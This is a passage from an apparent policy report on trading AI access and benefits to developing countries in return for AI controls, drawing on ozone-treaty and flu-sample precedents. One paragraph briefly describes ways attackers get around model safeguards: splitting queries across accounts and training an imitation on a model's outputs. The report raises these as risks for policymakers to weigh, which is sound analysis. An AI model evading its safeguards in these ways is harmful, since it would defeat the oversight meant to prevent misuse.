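By contrast, in July 2024 the Assembly adopted another Chinese proposal, a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, without a vote and with American support. Nearly all governments seem willing to endorse help for poor countries, but far fewer seem willing to endorse criticism of export controls, even in a text with no legal force.

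### Large developers, data-centre hosts and countries with little computing

Developing countries, grouped together as "the Global South", want different things from an AI agreement. India and Brazil both have large markets and ambitions to develop AI, but Brazil's president, Lula, thinks regulation is overdue, while India considers it too early. India has also sought special terms from the United States, so it would probably bargain mainly for itself.

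Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand host data centres, or want to, and depend on a steady supply of American chips. A host country might agree to inspections in return for predictable licences, since it already accepts American conditions, as the Gulf states do.

The Democratic Republic of Congo and Sierra Leone have little computing power to limit, so they would worry more about a ban on free models, which they would need foreign money and staff to enforce. They also have the least to offer in return, which may be why their ministers so strongly emphasize having a say.

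Rivalries between neighbours divide these groups. At the Council's 2025 meeting, Asif said that India had used autonomous munitions against Pakistan during their fighting that May. George replied, without naming Pakistan, that a neighbouring country had sponsored terrorism for decades under the protection of nuclear weapons. Each government would want to know how the other was using its data centres before opening its own to inspectors.

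## Agreements that gave developing countries something in return

Developing countries have sometimes refused to cooperate on a global problem until they got something in return. China and India stayed out of a treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer until rich countries agreed to pay for replacing the chemicals. Indonesia stopped sharing flu samples, and within a few years vaccine makers were signing contracts that promised doses in return for samples. These are examples of access and benefit-sharing, an arrangement in which states that accept an obligation receive technology, money or a share of the gains.

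### Why China and India rejected the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s.

The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. From January 1990, members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later they had to stop selling to them. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that the trade limits were meant to stop companies from moving factories to countries outside the treaty.

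The 1987 Montreal Protocol gave a ten-year grace period to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person each year. It also promised them subsidies and technical information, but named no amounts.

China and India refused to join on these terms. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) describes their reasons. Developed countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of its CFCs, so both governments thought those countries should pay the whole cost of replacing them. India also feared having to depend on foreign companies for substitutes it could not make itself, and Indian critics of the treaty spoke of "green imperialism".

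China and India used only a small fraction of the world's CFCs, but they had more than a third of its population and were building up their industries. China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. According to Pfluger, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four had kept to the Montreal Protocol's rules for developing countries. The rich countries' cuts would then have achieved very little, which gave China and India a strong bargaining position.

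### The bargain reached in London

The members of the Montreal Protocol met in London in June 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 2000 for developed countries. They also created the Multilateral Fund to help developing countries comply. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the fund's initial size as $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if other countries joined the protocol. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if "other major consumers" joined.

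The fund had to meet "all agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of switching to substitutes, which could include converting a refrigerator factory, retraining its workers and paying for patents. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries ran the fund. Without consensus, a decision needed a two-thirds majority that included most of each group, so neither donors nor recipients could outvote the other. Importing countries have never had comparable power over decisions in a supplier group.

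The London text also stated that developing countries' capacity to comply would "depend upon the effective implementation" of the promises on money and technology. A country that could not comply because this help was inadequate could notify the other members, who had to consider its case before starting any action against it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gave developing countries no comparable protection when suppliers added conditions to nuclear trade.

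The promise on technology was weaker. Members agreed to take "every practicable step" to transfer substitutes on fair terms, but private companies owned much of the technology. One developing country's delegate complained that rich governments could pass laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology, yet said they could not guarantee the transfer of harmless substitutes. The same complaint could arise over AI, since a government can ban a company from selling chips much more easily than it can make the company sell them cheaply.

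At the end of the meeting, India's delegate said the changes met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend signing. China's delegate also promised to recommend joining. Pfluger writes that both countries signed that month, but the meeting's report records only these promises. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* counts 17 countries that joined in the year after the London meeting.

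### What the fund delivered

The money came slowly at first. UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* records a speaker's complaint at the members' 1992 annual meeting that "a great many countries" had failed to pay their contributions. *The phase continues*, a 1995 article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reported that India had received just over $10 million of the about $2 billion it expected to need from the fund for the phase-out.

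Payments later grew, and by 2025 governments had pledged $5.14 billion and the fund had paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The fund has approved more than 10,000 projects in 144 developing countries, and those countries have completely phased out CFCs. Worldwide, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. Few international agreements have achieved anything similar, and this one cost donors only about $150 million a year.

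Developing countries still have to negotiate for the money every three years. In 2016 the members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but warm the climate, and the fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 rose to $965 million. For 2027 to 2029, the treaty's experts estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money and the rest was left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but a developing country that accepted new obligations based on the experts' estimate might disagree.

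### Money, trade penalties and substitutes

The timing suggests that money mattered a great deal to China and India. Both had refused a treaty that already threatened them with trade penalties, and both changed their position at the London meeting that created the fund. Pfluger considers the payments and technology transfer the dominant reason. But the first import ban had begun only six months before the meeting, and the bans on products were still to come. Some of the effect attributed to the fund may therefore have come from the approaching penalties.

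Many smaller countries joined without waiting for the money. The fund's first schedule of contributions lists 23 developing countries, including Brazil, Kenya and Mexico, that had already joined and would not have to pay in. Singapore had also joined, although it used too much of the chemicals to qualify for help and had to contribute. South Korea joined in 1992 without access to the fund's grants. It exported refrigerators and cars, so it had good reason to fear the trade penalties.

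In China, grants and trade pressure seem to have influenced different companies. Refrigerator makers with foreign customers had to give up CFCs to keep their markets. Foam makers sold mostly at home, where customers weren't demanding a change, and Pfluger reports that they needed the fund's grants as an incentive to switch.

Money and penalties would have worked far less well without substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals, and it and its competitors were developing replacements to sell. Without these, the fund would have had to compensate countries for doing without refrigeration, and no donor would have paid for that. But substitutes alone did not bring China and India into the treaty, because the new chemicals cost more and foreign companies controlled them.

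The combination is hard to reproduce. Pfluger concludes that other agreements will probably not succeed in the same way unless they offer clear, affordable payments and back them with the threat of economic sanctions.

### Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples

Flu viruses change constantly, so the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates a network of laboratories that track them. Countries send in samples, and the laboratories supply suitable strains to vaccine makers. Until 2011 a country that provided a sample had no claim to any vaccine made from it.

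In the mid-2000s, governments feared that the H5N1 bird flu virus would start spreading easily between people. By 16 February 2007, Indonesia had 81 human cases and 63 deaths, according to WHO figures cited by the American Society of International Law. No other country had more deaths.

Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO around the end of 2006. Its officials had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, according to a Reuters report carried by Devex. They said laboratories had repeatedly broken the WHO's guidelines on sharing. WATTAgNet's *indonesia criticised for not sharing h5n1 samples* also reports the complaint that companies used the samples to make vaccines that poor countries could not afford.

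Indonesia's government argued that the viruses belonged to the country, citing national sovereignty and the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that recognises countries' rights over their genetic resources (Fidler 2008). Negotiators wrote the treaty with plants and animals in mind, so applying it to a virus that kills people was a strained reading.

Critics considered the refusal reckless. Project Syndicate's *When “Sovereignty” Risks Global Health* claimed that since 2005 Indonesia had shared samples from only two of more than 135 infected people. Withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists could have missed a change that made the virus spread more easily. But the complaint about vaccines was also justified, because factories could make far fewer doses than the world would need and rich countries had already reserved much of the supply.

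The refusal led the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, to pass a resolution on sharing viruses and vaccines in May 2007 and to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Countries agreed to share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. In return, vaccine makers that want the samples must sign a contract with the WHO and choose commitments from a list. They can, for instance, donate at least 10% of their vaccine production in a pandemic or reserve at least 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year towards preparedness.

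The framework is not a treaty, but its contracts with companies are binding. The annual payments have helped fund laboratories and training in developing countries. The promise of vaccines matters much more, but no flu pandemic has yet tested it.

The framework also has a gap because it was written for physical samples. A company can now make some vaccines from a virus's genetic sequence, which it may be able to download without signing an agreement.

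### How Covid-19 changed the demands

Covid-19 exposed both weaknesses. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine from the sequence without a sample of the virus. The flu framework did not apply to a coronavirus, so manufacturers owed nothing under it. Rich countries bought most of the early doses. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments restricted travel from southern Africa.

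Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in early 2022, and the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce, at least half of it as donations. But negotiators could not agree on how this would work, so they left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. As PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, points out, the agreement will open for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, so no country is bound by it yet.

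Talks on the annex began in July 2025 and missed their first deadline, in May 2026. The Assembly then gave them another year. Two proposals are on the table:

- **The African countries' "federated" model:** Countries or regions would keep control of samples and genetic data. A manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before getting access.
- **The European Union's "hybrid" model:** It also uses a network of laboratories and databases coordinated by the WHO, but differs on where the samples and data are held, how they are shared and when a company's obligations begin.

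According to Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, both models in dispute include legally binding contracts. One would write complete standard contracts into the annex, while the other would set minimum requirements and let the WHO negotiate with each company. By December 2025, more than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, had submitted draft contracts because they preferred to settle the terms in advance rather than trust someone to negotiate for them in an emergency.

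Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that developing countries from several regions again asked for binding contracts in September 2026. Pakistan refused to accept "voluntary contributions or goodwill assistance" instead. The European Union's chief negotiator had criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, nearly twenty years after its own refusal, replied that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

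The positions had changed little by November. Algeria, speaking for the African countries, said that a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience" would not earn the trust of those who supply the samples (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The annex was still unfinished in December 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. The United States, home to many of the largest drug companies, left the WHO in January 2026 and is not taking part in the talks.

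Developing countries are asking for more than they accepted in 2011. They want an agreement that covers all dangerous pathogens and their genetic data, with contracts settled before anyone gets access. Covid-19 is probably the main reason, but Indonesia had made the basic argument long before the pandemic, and advances in genetic sequencing would have forced governments to revise the flu rules anyway.

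After millions of deaths, developing countries hardened their demands rather than accept whatever terms they could get, because they remembered who had received the vaccines. An AI-enabled attack could have the same effect, especially if the weapon were a pathogen, because rich countries might then be asking developing countries to sign AI controls while again getting vaccines first.

### What the two cases suggest for AI

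China and India could demand payment because their CFC factories might have cancelled out everyone else's cuts. No developing country has that power over advanced chips. But limits on open-weight models, like flu tracking, need the cooperation of nearly every government, so even Malawi would have something to offer. Small countries are also easy to threaten, though, and the coalition might find threats cheaper than payments.

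Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, argues that withholding virus samples is an unreliable way for governments to get vaccines, because companies can often find the same virus or its sequence elsewhere. He proposes attaching companies' obligations to the approval and sale of products, which require governments' permission. In AI, this approach would favour India and Brazil, whose markets companies want, over countries with few paying customers.

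The ozone and flu bargains were also fairly safe for the countries that provided the benefits. A refrigerator maker that received a substitute chemical no longer needed CFCs, and a donated flu vaccine can't be used to start an epidemic. Chips and model weights, like enrichment plants, are dual-use, so offering them as a benefit means sharing the same technology that the controls are meant to restrict.

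The Montreal Protocol was relatively easy to enforce because non-members lost trade and scientists could measure the chemicals in the air. In November 2026 its members were still discussing a gap between reported emissions of the gas HFC-23 and the amount found in the atmosphere. No instrument can detect a copied AI model in this way. Donors' commitments were harder to enforce, since the treaty had no comparable penalty for a rich country that paid late. Even so, it gave developing countries much firmer promises than resolution 1540, which only invited others to help them.

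The flu contracts bind companies, but a government can still stop a company from keeping its promise. In 2021 India, then a major supplier of Covid-19 vaccines to poor countries, halted most vaccine exports when its own epidemic worsened. The American order of June 2026 did much the same to Anthropic's customers. A contract with an American AI company would therefore be worth little to a developing country unless the US government also promised not to interfere.

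Both bargains took years. China joined the Montreal Protocol almost four years after governments adopted it, and developing countries then had until 2010 to give up CFCs. The flu framework came more than four years after Indonesia's refusal, and the pandemic talks are nearly five years old. The ozone layer could withstand a ten-year grace period, but a coalition trying to prevent a second AI attack would want cooperation within months, so it would need to offer something it could deliver quickly.

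## What access to AI could be offered in return

A coalition that wanted countries to sign within months could offer access to its AI models almost at once, because a company can open accounts in a new country within days, whereas data centres and research institutes take years to build. But access over the internet can be lost just as quickly, and most of the technology that a recipient could keep would also be useful to a future attacker.

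### Proposals to exchange benefits for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) set out an early version of such a bargain. O'Keefe, who had worked at OpenAI, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies invite most other states to join an agreement. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits (especially with members in the Global South), and keep advanced chips from non-members. The benefits would compensate governments for the burden of regulating, and the chip controls would stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A member that broke the rules would risk losing its chip supply.

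O'Keefe wanted the recipients to say which benefits they would find attractive, and warned that China might offer technology with fewer conditions. China's AI cooperation organisation has since started work with 29 signatories, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026).

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest catalogue of possible benefits. It distinguishes three reasons for sharing: to help poorer economies grow, to let countries shape their own technology, and to advance the leading states' interests, for instance by rewarding governments that accept safety rules. An offer can serve one aim and damage another. For example, cheap subscriptions to an American model might help Kenya's economy but make Kenya more dependent on the United States.

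The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes chips the main reward. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", a new international agency would certify each country's AI regulation, and uncertified countries could not import advanced chips. India would gain little from this, since its companies can generally already buy such chips without a licence. Dennis and colleagues warn about a similar tactic, in which a leading state restricts technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offers to ease the restriction as a benefit.

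The philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, whether or not they helped create it, though they concede that most people do not yet need AI to secure their basic rights. If everyone does have this claim, people don't lose it when their government refuses to sign an agreement. The coalition could still withhold whatever was dangerous to share, but it would be wrong to hold back a harmless tool for diagnosing malaria as a bargaining chip.

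### Use of models over the internet

American companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could supply access to AI, with their government's permission. In early 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere. Dennis and colleagues estimate that this was at least 20% of average income in low-income countries. At that price, subscriptions for a million teachers and nurses would cost $240 million a year, though a bulk buyer would presumably pay less.

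Companies could charge less in poor countries, but people elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Subsidies for named hospitals and schools would avoid that problem. They would also add more access than a general discount would, because companies already let people in most countries use limited versions for free.

The company can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close suspicious accounts. Its safeguards sometimes fail, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5, but it can fix them for every user at once. It can also cut off a whole country within hours, as the June 2026 order showed.

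### Subsidised computing time

A developing country could also get time on chips in someone else's data centre, which its researchers would use over the internet. Cloud companies would supply the machines, and governments, charities or development banks would pay. If an Nvidia H100 rents for about $2.50 an hour, a university could use 100 of them all year for about $2.2 million.

A provider could offer raw computing power or ready-made AI tools. Raw computing power suits skilled researchers because they can run any software on it, but that includes open-weight models with their safeguards removed. Ready-made tools are easier to supervise but less useful for original work.

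Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify what customers are doing to spot anyone training a high-risk model. This would probably miss a small group using a finished model, so providers would also need to check customers' identities. Universities could help by vouching for their own staff.

The provider can end the service as easily as a company can close an account on its model. A researcher could still keep any data and small models produced before the cut-off, if the agreement allowed it.

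### Chips in inspected data centres

Some governments will want AI chips on their own territory. The coalition's chipmakers could supply them if inspectors can visit and check how the owner uses them. Even a modest data centre with a thousand advanced chips would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the host country would have to provide the electricity.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes donor-funded "governed chips" for the Global South, with built-in safety features and regional bodies to certify them. The regional approach has a political advantage, since an African government might admit African inspectors more readily than American ones. Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear inspections are a precedent.

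Other proposals aim to preserve the American lead in computing power. CNAS (2025) recommends secure data centres in the Gulf, with safeguards to keep the host countries from overtaking the United States. A host government could fairly say that such safeguards protect American advantage and do little to stop terrorists.

The main danger is that a government accepts the chips, then expels the inspectors and keeps the chips, much as India used a supplied reactor for military purposes. O'Keefe therefore wants any shared assets to be safe even if the recipient abandons the agreement.

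Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new permit. That would protect the supplier, but it would also let the supplier shut down a data centre that the host had paid to build. With ordinary chips, the coalition could only refuse repairs and replacements, and the host could keep using the chips for years.

### A shared research centre

Several governments could jointly fund a laboratory where researchers from every member country would have a right to work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would build or buy AI systems and distribute them to people whom companies serve badly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists similar plans for a joint laboratory as a way to encourage countries to sign a safety treaty.

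A centre that trained its own leading models would be extremely expensive. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for a single training run could cost $1 billion by 2027. Adapting existing models for crops, diseases and languages would cost far less and probably help more people.

The laboratory could keep model weights on its own machines, but its visitors would learn how to build such systems, and one of them might steal the weights, as A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs. If a treaty established the laboratory, no single member could lawfully close it. The host government could still refuse visas to researchers it disliked, so the location would matter a great deal. Neither the treaty nor the laboratory could be ready within months of an attack.

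### Training and development funds

Money for teachers, electricity and internet connections is much less likely to help an attacker than chips or models are. It would also help poor countries carry out the controls, which need trained officials.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Over two to four years, the fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity acquire a minimum of skills, data, computing power and usable models. It would also help them write national AI strategies, which 84% of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. Representatives of the recipients would sit on its steering committee alongside donors and UN agencies.

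The fund would depend on voluntary contributions. Technology companies might, for example, donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Guterres acknowledged that many earlier announcements of AI funding had no identified source for the money. An African summit announced a $60 billion fund in early 2025, but even if that money arrived, 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing.

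Two of the report's other ideas would make the money harder to withdraw. One copies the bonds that fund Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. Donor governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, investors buy bonds backed by those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds immediately. The other would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invests the same amount in AI, and a creditor can't easily reverse a cancellation. Both would suit a coalition that needs to act quickly.

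Debt relief would be especially welcome because many governments have little money to spare. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) recommends that they focus on getting businesses to use AI rather than on costly industrial policies. Training can have disappointing results if the graduates emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India stayed there.

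### A share of revenue

A compulsory payment could raise far more than donations. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States imposed a 1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales and spent the money in low-income countries. In November 2026 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, so the levy would have raised about $1.1 billion that quarter.

- **Annual sales:** 93% of $115.8 billion is $107.7 billion a quarter, or about $431 billion a year at the same rate.
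- **Levy:** 1% of that is about $4.3 billion a year.
- **Per person:** If low-income countries have about 700 million people, each person's share is a little over $6 a year.
- **Computing:** At $2.50 an hour, the whole sum would rent about 197,000 H100s all year, or one H100 for about two and a half hours per person.

The population figure is rounded and the rental price is assumed. At $4 an hour, the levy would pay to rent only about 123,000 chips.

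Six dollars would buy one person about nine days of a $20 monthly subscription, so dividing the money equally among individuals would achieve little. Malawi's 22 million people would together receive about $135 million a year, enough to rent roughly 6,000 H100s. Malawi probably couldn't use that many soon, and its government would do better to spend most of the money on electricity, internet connections and teachers.

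The levy would still be large by the standards of international aid. In one year it would raise more than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund had paid out by 2025. It would also exceed the roughly $2.5 billion that, according to the United Nations, an airline ticket charge has raised for the health agency Unitaid since 2006.

Nvidia would probably pass some of the cost of the levy on to the companies that buy its chips. Collecting the levy should be feasible, since the US government has already taken 15% of some chip sales to China. Persuading Congress to send the money abroad would be much harder. In 2023 only five of 31 wealthy countries met the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Congress could also repeal the levy at any time, and strict limits on computing power could reduce the chip sales that fund the payments.

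An older proposal, the Windfall Clause, would have AI companies promise a share of their profits above a very high threshold. Companies might agree because the promise costs them nothing until their profits pass that threshold. For the same reason, it offers little to a government that must decide this year whether to accept controls. Dennis and colleagues also describe how OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with any excess going to a nonprofit, and later planned to abandon the cap to attract investment.

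### Votes on the controls

Developing countries could also receive votes in the body that decides which chips and models to restrict. Dennis and colleagues call this "sharing governance". They cite a UN survey of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, which found that only the G7 countries took part in all seven and 118 took part in none.

Offering votes would cost the coalition very little money, although poor countries would need help to use them. ICT4Peace (2026) recommends a "funded seat at the table", which would presumably cover travel and specialist staff. The coalition would give up some control, but it could avoid giving every member a veto by adopting voting rules like the Multilateral Fund's.

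Members would also see confidential assessments of dangerous models, and a member might leak the details. To reduce that risk, the body could leave the most sensitive technical work to a small group of inspectors and let all members vote on the general rules. If a treaty granted these votes, the coalition could not lawfully remove them by itself, so they would be among the most durable benefits it could offer.

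Votes and material benefits are not substitutes for each other. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish between the claim to benefit from a technology and the claim to a say in how people govern it.

The coalition would also need a forum to negotiate these terms. In November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on governments to start discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up the proposal.

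### Would sharing AI defeat the controls?

An agreement that gave countries access to powerful AI as a reward might spread the capability it was meant to contain. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from misuse could entirely outweigh the benefits of sharing. They add that poorer countries could suffer most from a cross-border attack, because they have fewer resources to respond.

The usual reply is that supervised use differs from possession. Suppose a laboratory in Jakarta uses a powerful model to study viruses. If the model stays on the developer's servers, every request passes through the developer's safeguards, and the developer can investigate a worrying pattern of requests. If the laboratory has the weights, an employee can copy them, remove the safeguards and use the model unmonitored. Chips under the laboratory's control pose a similar problem, because they will run any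 model someone loads onto them.

This reply is mostly right, but supervision is weaker than it sounds. Users find ways around safeguards, and a patient attacker can spread questions across several accounts. A customer can also train an imitation on a model's answers, and so gain some of the benefits of possessing the model itself. Companies can limit this by capping each customer's use, though the caps may also hinder honest researchers.

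Supervision has a drawback for the recipient as well. A foreign company looking for misuse may have to inspect what a health ministry or university asks its model. A government might reasonably refuse to send patient records or security plans through such a system.

Publishing the weights would avoid that problem and cost the recipient nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists access for developing regions among the main benefits of open release. But the coalition would be giving away what it wanted other countries to restrict, so it could safely publish only models too weak to help much in an attack.

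*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions without an alternative push users towards less transparent suppliers. This supports offering supervised access, because a hospital with a good, affordable service has less reason to seek out an unrestricted model. The argument doesn't apply to attackers, who want an unsupervised model and won't give it up for a subsidy. Sharing access could therefore persuade governments to cooperate with a ban on dangerous models, but the ban would still be needed.

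Some tools are safer to share than others. A system that detects outbreaks from public health data would be useful everywhere but would do little to help someone design a pathogen. The supplier would also benefit after a biological attack, because earlier warning in one country protects its neighbours. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with such narrow applications and with basic digital infrastructure. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) also combines wider access with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

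### Guarantees against a cut-off

Closer supervision of the offer makes the recipient more dependent on the supplier. In 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that everyone on Earth should benefit from AI and "determine for themselves how best to use it", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A service that runs on OpenAI's servers, under OpenAI's rules, could let recipients benefit from AI but give them only part of the choice over how to use it.

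Dennis and colleagues point out that a country could end up worse off than if it had never received the service, because the supplier could later demand concessions by threatening to withdraw it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for most economies and recommends relying on trusted partners under "enforceable safeguards". For AI access, such safeguards would have to bind the supplier's government as well as the company.

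Nuclear trade offers a precedent. In 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency stocked a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, paid for by $150 million in donations. A country in good standing can buy from the reserve if exceptional circumstances cut off its normal supply and it cannot find fuel elsewhere. The country does not have to give up enrichment in return.

An international body could keep an AI reserve of chips and model weights in a secure data centre. If a supplier cut off a country without good cause, the body would run the model for that country's hospitals and ministries, without giving anyone the weights. Unlike uranium, which keeps almost indefinitely, the model and chips would soon be out of date, so suppliers would have to provide new ones regularly. The US government would have to promise in advance not to block them.

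Simpler guarantees could start sooner. The supplier's government could promise six months' notice before cutting off a whole country, while keeping the right to stop an individual user at once. It could put money in escrow for the recipient to collect if it broke the promise. The agreement could also let countries keep weaker open-weight models as a fallback.

Each guarantee would weaken the coalition's power to punish a government that broke the controls. An agreement could deal with this by allowing a country-wide cut-off only for a serious breach, confirmed by the body in which recipients have votes. In an emergency, the supplier could suspend access first and justify the decision within a few weeks. Washington would dislike submitting such decisions to anyone else, but without some outside check the recipient would again depend on an assurance like the one India received in June 2026.

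## How governments might decide after an attack

A government offered AI access in return for accepting controls would have to weigh the benefits of access against the drawbacks of the controls. Writing this comparison as a formula helps show why two sensible governments could reach opposite decisions, although ministers would not use one themselves.

### A rule for accepting or refusing

By this rule, a government gains from accepting the controls if:

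**(r × H) + (k × A) + (s × P) > D + E + L**

The left side adds up the gains and the right side adds up the losses:

- **r × H (lower risk):** H is the harm another attack would do to the country. r is how much the country's own participation lowers the yearly chance of one.
- **k × A (access):** A is the yearly value of the technology or money on offer, beyond what the country could get anyway. k is the chance that the supplier delivers it.
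- **s × P (penalties avoided):** P is the yearly damage that refused chips or trade sanctions would do. s is the chance that the coalition would impose them.
- **D (slower development):** The business and public services the country loses because of the limits.
- **E (enforcement):** The cost of officials, inspections and court cases.
- **L (dependence):** The expected loss from relying more on a supplier that could later cut the country off or demand concessions.

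The numbers below are invented. The small country has 20 million people and hardly any data centres, while the large one has a billion people and its own AI companies. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Term | Small country | Large country |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 0.1% × 5,000 = 5 | 0.2% × 500,000 = 1,000 |
| Access | 50% × 60 = 30 | 50% × 2,000 = 1,000 |
| Penalties avoided | 25% × 40 = 10 | 25% × 4,000 = 1,000 |
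| Total gain | 45 | 3,000 |
| Slower development | 15 | 4,000 |
| Enforcement | 20 | 300 |
| Dependence | 5 | 700 |
| Total cost | 40 | 5,000 |
| Answer | Accepts, by 5 | Refuses, by 2,000 |

The small country's answer depends on how much it trusts the supplier. If it puts the chance of delivery at 40% instead of 50%, the access is worth only $24 million, its total gain falls to $39 million, and it refuses. Another sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026 could easily lower its estimate by that much.

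Slower development matters most to the large country. If the coalition limited only the very largest training runs and the country's loss fell from $4 billion to $1.5 billion, the country would accept, provided the narrower limit was still more than half as effective at preventing attacks as the original controls. It would also accept the original controls if it thought penalties were more than 75% likely. If the coalition changed only its offer of access, it would have to more than triple that offer for the country to accept.

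Lower risk accounts for only $5 million of the small country's gains, even though an attack would cost it $5 billion. Most of its protection comes from what other countries do, which it gets whether or not it signs. Its own signature would matter more if nearly everyone else had already joined, because attackers would then have few other places to go. Governments therefore have a reason to wait for each other. A treaty could reduce this problem by taking effect only once a set number of countries had joined.

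*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the leading AI powers. It compares the value of an equal agreement with what a country could expect from racing ahead, given the risk of catastrophe, and finds that even a country with an 80% chance of winning the race might gain by joining. If the leader still refused, the trailing country could offer it concessions. After an attack, the leading powers would probably have to offer concessions to Malawi, because they would need its cooperation and it has no race to win.

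*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests a similar model for "the most important nations". It assumes that signatories see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s. That may be a fair assumption about governments that propose an agreement, but it is a much less safe one about those they ask to join.

### Between yes and no

A government has more than two possible answers:

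- **Open refusal:** It rejects the controls and says so.
- **Acceptance with reservations:** It agrees to most of the controls but formally excludes or reinterprets some of them. A Security Council resolution allows no formal reservations, but a government can still announce its own reading, as Pakistan did in 2004 when it ruled out inspections of its nuclear sites.
- **Acceptance on paper only:** It passes a law and sends in reports, but does little to enforce the law.
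- **Full implementation:** It trains officials, inspects data centres and prosecutes violators.

The small country in the example has a strong incentive to accept on paper only. If it passes a law for $2 million and then does nothing, it still receives the access and avoids the penalties, which are together worth $40 million. After the cost of the law and $5 million for dependence, it is $33 million ahead, compared with only $5 million under full implementation.

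Full implementation would be the country's better choice only if the coalition had a greater than 70% chance of catching it and withdrawing the benefits. If donors paid the $20 million cost of enforcement, but only for governments that carried it out, a chance of just over 20% would be enough. Paying for enforcement could therefore be cheaper than trying to catch cheating. It would also help governments that wanted to comply but lacked the staff, a common problem under resolution 1540.

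### How four kinds of state might answer

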